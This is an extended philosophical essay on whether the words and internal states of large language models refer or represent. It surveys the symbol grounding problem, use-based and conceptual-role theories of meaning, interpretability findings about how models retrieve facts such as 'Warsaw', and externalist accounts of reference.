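# Representation and reference in language models without a correspondence theory of meaning

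## The symbol grounding problem and what remains without it

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols in a system get their meaning from something other than more symbols. It arose in the philosophy of artificial intelligence as a difficulty for programs that manipulate symbols by rule. It now figures mostly in arguments about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Some philosophers hold that the problem depends on a theory of meaning that nobody has to accept, so researchers can set it aside. Even if they are right, questions about reference and representation remain. A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" produces a word that people use for a city, through internal states that researchers can find and change. This leaves open whether the model's word refers to that city, whether any of those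 states represents it, and what would make either true.

### The dictionary and the room

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad 1990) illustrates the problem with someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry explains unknown characters using other unknown characters, so looking them up only leads to more characters. Harnad thought this was difficult but possible for an adult, since codebreakers do something similar by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. He thought it was impossible for a learner with no first language, and he considered a purely symbolic mind to be in that position.

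Harnad defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, that explicit rules combine purely according to their shape. An observer can systematically interpret the whole system as being about things, but that interpretation comes from the observer, much as the meaning of a book comes from the heads of its readers. Harnad's remedy was to tie the elementary symbols to the senses. A learned detector picks out what is constant in the shapes that horses cast on the retina, the symbol "horse" names that category, and definitions combine such names into further symbols. He expected neural networks to do the detecting, but he denied that they are symbol systems themselves, because their internal patterns are not taken apart and recombined under a formal syntax. Language models are neural networks, so the problem as he stated it in 1990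 may not apply to their internal states. He does apply it to their words, and in *Language Writ Large* (2024) he argues that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensory and motor contact that would connect its words to their referents.

The dictionary puzzle descends from the Chinese Room thought experiment. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot understand, and English rules for which characters to hand out in response to the characters handed in. He recognizes the characters only by their shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions about it, and his output the answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is never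 enough for understanding.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know that the story was about a hamburger. This answer assumes that a man must understand whatever a system inside him understands, which a defender of the systems reply can deny.

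Searle's 1980 conclusion was about understanding. He later restated it in terms of intentionality, the feature of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives this definition and points out that the 1980 argument does not directly support the restatement. The distinction matters because a frog's brain may well contain a state that is about a fly, although no frog understands a language.

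### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applies these worries to language models through a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages over an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

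O handles small talk well because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has noticed that "coconut" appears in the same sort of message as "mango", and it replies with something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this, but in Bender and Koller's view the reply makes sense only because A reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon from them. They argue that O fails here because the task requires "the ability to map accurately between words and real-world entities". When they gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model of the day, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

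The story combines two claims. The first is a prediction that a system with nothing but text would reveal this limitation in its answers. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, undermines the prediction by adding two more islanders who talk only about fending off bears with sticks. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give A sound advice without ever having encountered a stick. Failing to help A also wouldn't show a lack of understanding, since most people understand the word "stick" and could not help either. The prediction has failed for language models. The second claim is that O's words would lack meaning for O however good the advice. Good advice cannot refute this claim, which depends on what meaning is.

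Bender and Koller explicitly define meaning as a relation between form, which is any observable realization of language, and something outside language. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where each pair (*e*, *i*) joins an expression *e* to a communicative intent *i* that a speaker can use it to evoke. These intents are about the world, or about some abstract or imagined one. A second relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, joins each expression to its standing meaning in the language. Bender and Koller leave open what standing meanings are, except that these must have an interpretation, such as a way of testing them for truth against a model of the world. Text contains only the expressions, and they argue that a learner who sees only one member of each pair cannot recover the other. Their argument depends almost entirely on this definition of meaning.

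### Correspondence theories of meaning

According to a correspondence theory of meaning, an expression has meaning because it maps to something non-linguistic, as "stick" maps to sticks and "Warsaw" to a city on the Vistula. Gubelmann adds that such theories usually start from single words or concepts and treat a language as a system that one can study apart from its speakers. He contrasts them with pragmatic theories, in which an expression's meaning lies in a community's norms for using it correctly and the basic unit is a whole speech act, such as a claim.

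Gubelmann counts Bender and Koller among the correspondence theorists. This is slightly unfair, since they define meaning in terms of speakers' intentions and leave open what standing meanings are. But the label fits their octopus story, where O's shortcoming is that it cannot match words to objects. If that matching gives words their meaning, then the words a system uses without it are meaningless, and the grounding problem follows. Gubelmann argues that meaning comes from elsewhere, in which case the problem does not arise in this form.

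Giving up the correspondence theory of meaning doesn't require giving up the correspondence theory of truth, the view that a sentence is true when it agrees with the facts. Someone can explain what "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" means entirely by how people use it and still hold that a fact about Poland makes it true.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes structural correspondence as a way of pairing a model's internal states with things in the world so that the relations among the states preserve the relations among the things. For example, Abdou and colleagues found a modest tendency for colour words to produce similar activity in a language model when the colours look similar. This is a measurable fact about a network, and a person with any theory of word meaning can accept it. Whether it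 helps give the states content is disputed, and Williams thinks the correspondence alone is not enough.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises the vectors in a series of layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is called an activation vector, and can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's vector. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), attention allows the vector for "it" to take up information from "class". A second component, the feed-forward network, then transforms each vector separately.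 After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

Training sets the numerical weights that determine the model's output. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text that often contains trillions of words. Post-training then adapts it for use, typically with examples of good responses and human rankings of its answers.

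Researchers study a language model's internal states by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They also change an internal state to see how this affects the output, which is called an intervention.

### The state behind "Warsaw"

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) provide the example used throughout the philosophical discussion, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT2-Medium, a small early model, the capital of France as a sample and asked it for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they decoded the vector at the final token as though that layer were the last. The top word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after the feed-forward network of layer 19 added its output.

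They then inserted that contribution, itself a vector, while the model processed a nonsense string that repeated "table mug free China", and "Beijing" rose to first place. The results were less consistent across the whole set of countries. On average, the correct capital rose from about tenth place to third, and it came first 21.3% of the time. The insertion had no real effect in about 37% of cases, and with Armenia it produced "Vienna".

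*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) examined this sequence in larger models, copying internal states from one prompt into another in four of them. Late in the network, copying the final token's state from a prompt about Japan's capital into one about France's made the model answer "Tokyo". Early in the network, the same swap did almost nothing, but swapping the states at the country's name worked 90 to 100% of the time. In the middle layers, swapping the final token's state mostly changed which question the model answered. For example, a state from a prompt about the language of Japan changed the answer from "Paris" to "French". For a prompt about Poland's capital, this suggests that the final token's state encodes "capital of" first, and that the particular answer reaches it from the word "Poland" some ten or more layers later.

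The fact about Warsaw also has no single location in the model. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that for most facts the subject's vector has to pass through several layers, often not adjacent ones, before the model can give the answer, and that at least one other set of layers could usually do the same job. "The Warsaw state" is therefore shorthand here for the activity at the final token in the late layers, where a swap would change the answer to another city.

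### What the Warsaw state leaves open

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational item that carries the content, from the content itself, which is what the vehicle is about. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends this distinction to people who study neural networks because they often use the word "feature" for both. It can mean a direction in the network's activation space or what that direction represents, such as a dog's snout.

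The swapping experiments do fairly well at finding a vehicle for "Warsaw", but they do not determine its content. The state might be about the city or the English word, or it might indicate only that this token is likely to come next. Each of these possible contents sets a different standard of correctness. In Merullo and colleagues' nonsense string, for example, "Beijing" was the right capital but the wrong continuation, because the pattern called for "China".

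Anyone who drops the correspondence theory of meaning still has to say whether the model's word "Warsaw" refers. Reference is the relation between a word or state and the particular thing or kind it is about. They also have to say whether the model's Warsaw state is a representation at all, or just a link in the causal chain that ends in a printed word. If it is a representation, something must give it one content rather than another, and an account of what does this is called a theory of content.

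There is little reason to expect an answer about a word's meaning to carry over to a model's internal state. People used "Warsaw" long before any model printed it, and they correct one another when they get it wrong, but nobody speaks in activation vectors. Gubelmann makes the same point about Mentalese, the inner language that some theories of mind postulate. People do not use its symbols under shared norms, so the symbols cannot get their meaning from such norms. He replies that there is no good reason to posit inner symbols in language models, though he grants that new findings could change this. But a representation need not be a symbol, and the horse detector in Harnad's own proposal was explicitly a nonsymbolic representation. Mollo and Millière accordingly speak of a "vector grounding problem", which concerns the activation vectors themselves.

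Bender and Koller considered whether neural representations might count as meanings and concluded that they do not, because they lack interpretations and would not enable anyone to build a coconut catapult. Their conclusion is about linguistic meaning. Williams observes that whether a model understands English expressions is strictly a different question from whether it has internal representations of non-linguistic things. A word can also refer without any internal representation behind it. The name "Warsaw" in a printed atlas refers to the city, although the atlas has no internal states that could have content.

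## Meaning as use: public norms and roles in reasoning

Philosophers who reject the correspondence theory of meaning usually explain meaning by use instead. Some say a word means what it does because a community has public norms for using it correctly. Others say its meaning comes from the role that the word, or the concept behind it, plays in an individual's reasoning. The difference matters for language models because a model's internal states have no public use but might have a role in something like reasoning.

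### Gubelmann's argument

Gubelmann defends the public version for language models. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The symbol grounding problem arises for a language model only if the model works with an inner language of symbols, or if a correspondence theory of meaning is true.
2. There is no good reason to suppose that language models have such an inner language.
3. There is no good reason to accept a correspondence theory of meaning, because a pragmatic theory does better.
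4. So the problem does not arise for language models.

Harnad originally aimed the symbol grounding problem at a theory of the human mind. On that theory, which Jerry Fodor did the most to develop, thinking is computation over symbols in an unconscious "language of thought", and those symbols must get their meaning from somewhere. Fodor posited this inner language because its grammar would explain two facts about thought. People can form an unlimited number of thoughts ("Sarah is Mary's daughter", "Sarah is Mary's daughter's daughter" and so on). Thought is also systematic, in that a person who can draw one inference of a given form can draw others of that form.

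Gubelmann found no comparable reason to posit an inner language in language models. He knew of no study showing that they are productive in Fodor's sense, and he thought their record on systematic inference was worse. Models from the generation of BERT, an early language model, did very well on inference tests that resembled their training data but often scored below chance on tests that did not. Current models carry out long deductions on unfamiliar material, which weakens this part of his case because they now show much of the behaviour that Fodor wanted to explain. It doesn't follow that Fodor's explanation is right for them, since a neural network may reason systematically without an inner language. But Gubelmann grants that decisive reasons to posit one would reopen his whole argument. His premises also support slightly less than he concludes. If nobody has a reason to posit an inner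 language, nobody can justifiably assert that the problem arises, but it might still arise.

According to the pragmatic theory, English speakers have norms by which "this is a dog" can serve to claim that something is a dog. No community has such norms for "tkr br drkg", so that string means nothing and refers to nothing. Given the norms, the word "dog" needs no further link to dogs. Gubelmann treats formal semantics in the same way. A formal semanticist may assign to "x is a capital" a set of objects in a mathematical model, which raises the question of what connects those objects with actual cities. He answers that semanticists use the formalism to analyse sentences that already have a meaning from their use, so it has no grounding problem of its own.

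Models can infer norms from the patterns that norms leave in text. For example, many people write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and correct those who write "Kraków". Gubelmann adds that this theory predicts no limit in principle on what models can do with language, whereas a correspondence theory predicts that they will fail at some tasks. He argues that the models' successes support his view.

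His own extension of the octopus story undercuts this last point. If an octopus can learn to give good advice from messages alone, a correspondence theorist can accept every success of the models and still say that their words are meaningless. Gubelmann in effect concedes this when he separates two problems called "grounding": an engineering problem that would remain however theorists thought about it, and a philosophical one that would disappear if they changed their theory of meaning. The models' successes are evidence only about the engineering problem, so the case for the pragmatic theory has to rest on how well it explains meaning.

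### Commitments, entitlements and "refers"

Gubelmann relies for that explanation on Robert Brandom, whose main work is *Making It Explicit* (1994). Brandom starts from what people do when they make claims. Someone who claims that the earth is flat takes on a commitment to justify the claim if another person challenges it, for instance with photographs from space. If the claim survives the challenge, the speaker becomes entitled to further claims, such as that nobody can fly around the world. Each participant in a conversation keeps track of the others' commitments and which of these the others are entitled to, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping.

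On this view, a word's meaning is the difference it makes to what follows from claims that contain it. "This ball is red" commits the speaker to "This ball is not white all over", but "This ball is old" does not, so "red" and "old" differ in meaning. Brandom's theory also includes norms for observation, which govern when someone looking at a ball may call it red, so the world has a place in the theory. But he denies that one can start with a relation between words and things and explain inference from there.

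Brandom explains reference through inference. From "Warsaw lies on the Vistula" and "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", one may infer "The capital of Poland lies on the Vistula". This inference substitutes one expression for another, and the substitution also works in reverse. Predicates behave differently, since one may infer "Warsaw is a city" from "Warsaw is a capital", but not the other way round. For Brandom, an expression stands for a particular thing if it allows two-way substitutions, and to hold that two names refer to the same thing is to accept the substitutions between them.

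This approach explains the verb "refers" separately, through anaphora, the relation between a pronoun and the earlier expression it picks up, as "it" picks up "Warsaw" in "I visited Warsaw, and it was cold". Suppose Anna says, "That dreary place has good museums." Somebody else can say, "The city that Anna referred to as 'that dreary place' is Warsaw." The long subject phrase takes its reference from Anna's words, as a pronoun would, and the whole sentence lets listeners substitute "Warsaw" for "that dreary place". So "refers" is a device for building complex pronouns. "Warsaw" does refer to Warsaw, but saying so does not identify the relation that gave the word its meaning.

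On this account, reference seems fairly easy for a chatbot. If it prints "Warsaw", a reader can say, "The city it referred to is on the Vistula", and the phrase works as well as it did with Anna. The remaining question is whether readers can properly pick up a chatbot's words in this way or are only pretending to, as they might with words scratched in sand by the wind.

### States that no community uses

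Brandom's account does not extend to activation vectors, which nobody asserts, challenges or refers back to with a pronoun. Gubelmann's reply to the vector grounding problem, that a pragmatic theory does not require words to connect to the world at all, is a good answer for words but not for vectors. Researchers say that a state represents Warsaw because it seems to carry the answer to a question, and because changing the state changes the answer. Whether or not the state is a symbol, they still need an account of what makes that description true, or a reason to give it up.

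When researchers label a direction in activation space "Warsaw" and correct one another's labels, their norms govern the label, which is a word in their own language. This doesn't make them a community that uses the direction itself, which did whatever it does in the model before anyone labelled it.

On Brandom's view, what something represents is a status it acquires within a practice of giving and assessing reasons. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that a model's inner picture of the world, however detailed, is therefore only an artifact whose significance depends on the people who interpret it. This position is consistent, but the same reasoning would apply to a frog, which takes no part in giving and assessing reasons either. Yet biologists explain how a frog catches flies partly by saying what its brain states carry information about.

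Pragmatists do not have to go so far. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* uses the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between two ways of representing. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank because its needle varies with that level, while a claim represents by its place in a network of inferences. Someone who explains claims in Brandom's way can therefore still say that the Warsaw state represents as a gauge does, but would need a different theory to explain that state's content.

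### Whether models take part in the practice

Critics of the norm view mostly accept that people gave the words in the training text their meaning. They doubt that this is enough to make the words meaningful when a model produces them.

Harnad compares a language model to a dictionary, whose words are "parasitic" on the experience of the lexicographers who wrote it. He and his colleagues treat a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. They find that a reader must already know what about 1,000 words refer to in order to learn all the others from definitions, and that many different sets of that size would do. Harnad thinks a language model is like a reader who knows none of the words and so cannot begin, however much text it has. He exempts function words such as "if", which have rules of use but no referents.

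A pragmatist can accept the result about dictionaries, because it concerns how a learner could get from definitions to referents, while the norm view concerns what it is for a word to have a meaning. Training text contains arguments, corrections and instructions as well as definitions, so it shows more of how words are used than a dictionary does. Harnad would say that this is still only text. That objection works if understanding a word requires sensory contact at some point, but pragmatists reject that assumption.

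Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They diagram two routes from a person's situation, *h*, to a set of propositions about the world. On the human route, the person consults and interprets texts, while on the model's route, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. Let *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) be the propositions that a suitably idealized person could reach by the human route, and *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) the propositions that a reader would take from the model's output. The model's answer is sound when *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*), and any proposition in the first set but not the second is a hallucination. The diagram also has an arrow for experience, directly from the person to the world. The model's route has no such arrow, and even its last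 step, from output to propositions, depends on the reader.

The diagram states the difference clearly but does not show that it matters for meaning. Floridi and colleagues allow that a person can learn that Paris is the capital of France from maps, documents and conversation, without visiting Paris. They can reply that such a person has had much other experience and belongs to a community that has contact with Paris. Their argument then depends on what belonging to a community involves. They say that people use models within normative practices, but that models do not participate in those practices. A model that prints "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment that it could defend. Penalizing an output in training changes the model's weights without the model accepting a reason.

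Floridi and colleagues present this as a reply to Gubelmann, whom they take to hold that models join the practice through training on human feedback. He does not say this; he claims that models can infer norms from patterns in text. He even holds that following a norm, rather than merely acting in accordance with it, requires the ability to decide not to follow it, a requirement that is hard for a language model to meet. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, likewise reads him as claiming only that norms leave traces that models can learn.

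Fenoglio's argument that models are not participants does not depend on how good they become. In an exchange with a model, only the human judges whether an answer is correct, and only humans answer for the consequences. An output that nobody takes up has no standing in the conversation. Undertaking a commitment means holding a position among others who can challenge and sanction the holder. No test of a system's behaviour could reveal such a position, so a more capable model is no closer to having it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

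Leighton agrees with much of this but still counts models as participants, because they are sensitive to norms even though they are not responsible under them. Suppose a user asks what Paris is known for, the model describes the Eiffel Tower, and the user explains that they meant Paris, Texas. The model apologizes and describes the Texan town. It has responded to the correction as the norms of conversation require. But in a new conversation it may repeat a mistake that a user corrected in the last one, and it does not treat its earlier statement as its own commitment. The commitments belong to developers, deployers and users.

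On Leighton's account, a model's sentences can be about the world even if the model has no intentions. Maps and inscriptions have no intentions, yet people draw inferences from them and correct them. A sentence is about the world if people are entitled to treat it that way within a practice where others can challenge it, its users withdraw it if it proves false, and observations and measurements can count against it, even if the model doesn't make them itself.

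Fenoglio and Leighton describe the same facts and disagree mainly over what counts as "participation". To understand reference, it is more useful to distinguish between making a claim with a word and the word having a meaning. If two programs exchange a sentence about Warsaw that no person ever reads, Fenoglio can reasonably say that nobody has claimed anything. Showing that the word "Warsaw" has lost its meaning would take a further argument. The critics are right that a model's words get their meaning from people, but Gubelmann held this view too.

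### Roles in reasoning

Conceptual role semantics is the kind of use theory that could apply to internal states. Its defenders, including Gilbert Harman and Ned Block, hold that a word's meaning depends on the role its associated concept plays in a person's reasoning and in guiding action. This role is specific to the individual, so the concept doesn't have to be used by a community. Piantadosi and Hill applied the theory to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that meaning can arise from relations among a system's internal states without reference to the world, and that the performance of language models is evidence that they have learned conceptual roles.

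The standard example is "and", which has two rules:

- Introduction: from *A* and *B* taken separately, infer *A* & *B*.
- Elimination: from *A* & *B*, infer *A*; from *A* & *B*, infer *B*.

If good inferences never lead from truth to falsehood, then by the introduction rule, *A* & *B* must be true whenever both parts are true. By the elimination rule, it cannot be true if either part is false. Together, the two rules settle the truth value of *A* & *B* in every case, so someone who reasons by them grasps the full meaning of "and" without having to find an object in the world that the word stands for.

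Other words, such as "capital", are harder. From "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" one can infer that Warsaw is a city, that it is in Poland and, usually, that Kraków is not the capital. Many people would also infer that the Polish government sits in Warsaw. That happens to be true, but the same inference fails for the Netherlands, whose capital is Amsterdam and whose government sits in The Hague. A person who gets this wrong may be confused about the word "capital", or only about the Netherlands.

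This question leads to the objection from holism. If every inference counts towards a concept's role, any difference in belief makes a difference in meaning. Two people who disagree about where the Dutch government sits would mean different things by "capital", and so would not really disagree. Two models with different training would never share a concept, and each update to a model's weights could change the meaning of everything in it. If only some inferences count, the theorist has to say which. Many philosophers have doubted that anyone can since W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The usual reply is that sharing a concept only requires similar roles.

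There is some evidence that different models represent concepts in similar ways. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had them supply the word. They then measured how similar the models' internal states were for each pair of concepts. Models that were good at supplying the word had much the same pattern of similarities, while weak models' patterns varied widely. The closer a model's pattern was to that of LLaMA3-70B, one of the strongest models tested, the better it did on other language and reasoning tasks (correlation 0.83). LLaMA3-70B's pattern also correlated with people's ratings of how similar two concepts are (0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older kind of word vector).

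This gives the theory only limited support. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that one cannot call two roles similar without already knowing which concepts in the two systems correspond. Xu and colleagues knew the correspondence because they had given every model the same English descriptions. They also measured similarity, which does not establish an inference from one concept to another. For example, "cat" and "dog" may lie close together in a model without any inference from "this is a cat" to "this is a dog".

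Whether what models learn from text amounts to inferential roles is a further question. Leighton thinks it does. If "X is a mammal" reliably comes before "X is warm-blooded" in the training text, a model learns to go from one to the other, and tracking such patterns is all that the role requires. But text also contains patterns that aren't inferences, such as "Warsaw" often coming before "Pact". To have learned an inferential role, a model would have to reach conclusions that hold in unfamiliar contexts and be able to use them as premises. One of Xu and colleagues' results is limited evidence of this. When they showed LLaMA3-70B a description with a nonsense label and then asked about the same description, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly ignored the label and gave the right word. This suggests that the model was doing more than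 looking up the nearest match, though finding a word for a description is still far short of reasoning with it.

Floridi and colleagues accept that models have systematic relations among their representations, but object that human conceptual roles are grounded in experience and social norms. This objection begs the question against anyone who thinks that internal role is all there is to meaning. It is stronger against Harman, who included perception and action in a concept's role, because a model that processes only text has much less of that role.

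Conceptual role theories also have trouble explaining mistakes. If a concept's role is whatever a system tends to infer with it, then bad inferences are part of the role, and the system can never misuse the concept. Other speakers supply the standard for a public word, but Fenoglio, following Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, argues that no fact about an isolated system can supply one. Conceptual role theorists have to say which of a system's tendencies make up the role and which are mistakes, without relying on what the concept means.

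### The electrical panel

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise a problem even for "and". They grant that two rules give its meaning and that models conform to them: "*A* and *B*" follows from *A* together with *B*, and each of *A* and *B* follows from "*A* and *B*". But the rules are templates, and *A* and *B* could stand for anything that has two states. An electrical panel whose lamp lights only when both switches are on has the same structure but does not express the concept of conjunction. So a model's "and" means "and" only if the sentences on either side of it already have meaning.

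A familiar fact about circuits makes the point sharper. The same circuit computes "and" or "or", depending on which voltage one reads as "true":

| Inputs | Output | If high is true | If low is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| low, high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
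| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

The third column is the truth table for "and", and the fourth is the one for "or". The two rules of inference have the same weakness. They define "and" if the steps they allow preserve truth. If the steps preserve falsehood instead, *A* & *B* is false exactly when both parts are false, so the rules define "or".

A defender can reply that a model's "and" belongs to a far larger network than a panel's. It interacts with "not" and "if", and with the model's answers to factual questions. Anyone who swapped true and false throughout would have to read the model as answering nearly every easy question wrongly. This is a good reason to reject the swap, but it depends on the facts, which lie outside the network of inferences. The larger network is still a structure that a large enough panel could share.

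The panel therefore shows only that an internal role does not fix an interpretation by itself. To conclude that a model's "and" is meaningless, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their separate argument that a model's sentences express nothing because the model lacks the necessary intentions. If the sentences get their content another way, such as from a community's norms, then the "and" between them can express conjunction. Block's version of the theory already allowed for something like this, since he made a concept's role in the head only one factor in meaning and its relation to the world a second.

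### The Warsaw state on each view

On the norm view, when a model prints "Warsaw", the word has its English meaning, and a reader who then uses the word is talking about the city. The internal state that produced the word is one of its causes and needs no content of its own. Counting the state as correct whenever the word it leads to is correct would give it content, but that content would depend on which norm the reader had in mind. A word can be right by one norm and wrong by another, as "Beijing" was in the nonsense string.

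Under conceptual role semantics, the Warsaw state has content if it has the right role, which researchers can investigate. A state that only makes the model likely to print "Warsaw" has a very limited role, closer to an instruction to say a word than to a concept of a city. A concept of Warsaw should also take the model from "the capital of Poland" to the Vistula, or to the distance from Berlin, without printing the name first. The state at the final token in the late layers is a poor candidate because little processing remains before the output. Earlier layers and other tokens are more promising. Even if researchers found a state with this richer role, the panel problem would remain, because the role alone would not make the state about Warsaw if something else could stand in the same pattern of relations.

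## Reference inherited from human speakers

Even if the pattern of relations inside a system cannot determine what its words refer to, the history of those words might. Externalists about reference hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how the speaker learned the word. Several philosophers conclude that a language model's words refer for much the same reason that most people's do. The model got "Warsaw" from people, who got it from other people, in a chain that goes back to the city.

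### Ignorance and error

Externalism about names began as a criticism of the description theory, which Saul Kripke attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On that theory, a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. For example, "Warsaw" would refer to Warsaw because the speaker thinks of it as the capital of Poland. Kripke objected in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about or are wrong about.

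Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) illustrates ignorance with Martha, who has lived for years in an isolated community and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist. He tells her only that Obama was not born in the United States. When Martha asks whether this is true, she is asking about Obama, although she knows nothing that identifies him uniquely. Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) illustrates error with Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from a sentence he has read, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved it. On the description theory, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and Luke would be right when he repeated the sentence. But he seems to be saying something false about Peano.

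In Kripke's alternative, someone first fixes the name's reference by pointing at the thing or describing it. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, and each refers to whatever the previous one referred to. A man who heard Richard Feynman's name in the market can refer to Feynman even if he could not tell him from another physicist and has forgotten who mentioned him. Kripke offered this as a sketch, and defenders of the description theory have since proposed subtler descriptions to deal with his cases.

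Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for natural kinds. He imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on the two planets draw the same inferences with the word "water", yet it refers to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. As with the electrical panel, the inferences do not settle the interpretation, but here the history of the word does. Putnam also pointed out that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but are still wrong if they call an elm a beech, because they use the word for whatever experts would call a beech.

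### A model's "Peano"

Suppose some ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence about Peano. Their trail is not about anyone, whereas a text message from Luke with the same words is about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model that prints the sentence is more like the ants or more like Luke. Those who choose the ants usually argue that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that the form of a string does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in training text have a history of people using them to refer. Luke has no special access to this history either. He thinks his use of the name traces back to the man who proved incompleteness, but it still traces back to Peano.

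Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think this depends on whether a model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, and that it doesn't require experience of the world beyond text. Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and has somehow learned to write fluently. Most people would say that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. This is a good reply to Harnad's demand for sensory contact. But Izzy is a person and can presumably mean something by a word, so the example does not show that a model could do the same.

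Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that the debate has often relied on theories of how mental states come to be about something, when it should have used theories of how words do. A model might fail every test for having mental states about things and still use words that are about things, because those words belong to a language that existed before the model did.

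Grindrod adapts two theories of words. Gareth Evans distinguished between the producers of a naming practice, who can recognize the named thing and add new information about it, and the consumers, who only take over what others say. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". A model is a consumer of every name it uses, which makes its words parasitic, as Harnad said, but not meaningless. Ruth Millikan compares words to devices that people keep copying because they are useful to both speaker and hearer. A use of a word has the word's meaning if this usefulness helps explain why someone or something reproduced the word, whatever they had in mind. The ants' trail fails this test because it is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks a language model passes, because training makes it sensitive to the circumstances in which people use a word. He thinks a program that just prints the most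 likely word to follow the last one fails. The two cases are hard to separate, because people's reasons for using a word also explain why it is common in text, and so why the simple program prints it.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that externalist theories first need adapting, because philosophers built them around human speakers. They imagine a neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a loan applicant a score of 550. The applicant wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and she can't find the answer in the network's weights. Their answer starts with how programmers trained the network, which was to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. For names, they suggest that a system can refer to the main causal source of a body of information it received in training, and this proposal doesn't appeal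 to intentions. To choose between possible adaptations, they ask which one would let people gain the most knowledge from the system's output. Gaining knowledge is a good reason to adopt an interpretation, but it is less clear why it should make the interpretation correct.

### The intention to keep a reference

Kripke also required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the aardvark's name does not refer to the emperor, even though it came from people who were talking about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but argue that models have no such intentions and that their outputs are therefore meaningless.

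Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case extends beyond names. In one example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false, so her intention fixes the meaning of "bat" even when another interpretation is more natural. Much the same is true of pronouns, of "tall" (compared with whom?) and of "boot", which in Britain can mean part of a car. More generally, the same string could belong to any number of possible languages, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the producer's attitudes can tie it to one of them. These attitudes need not be conscious. Sita only needs to have a separate concept for each kind of bat and to speak because of one of them.

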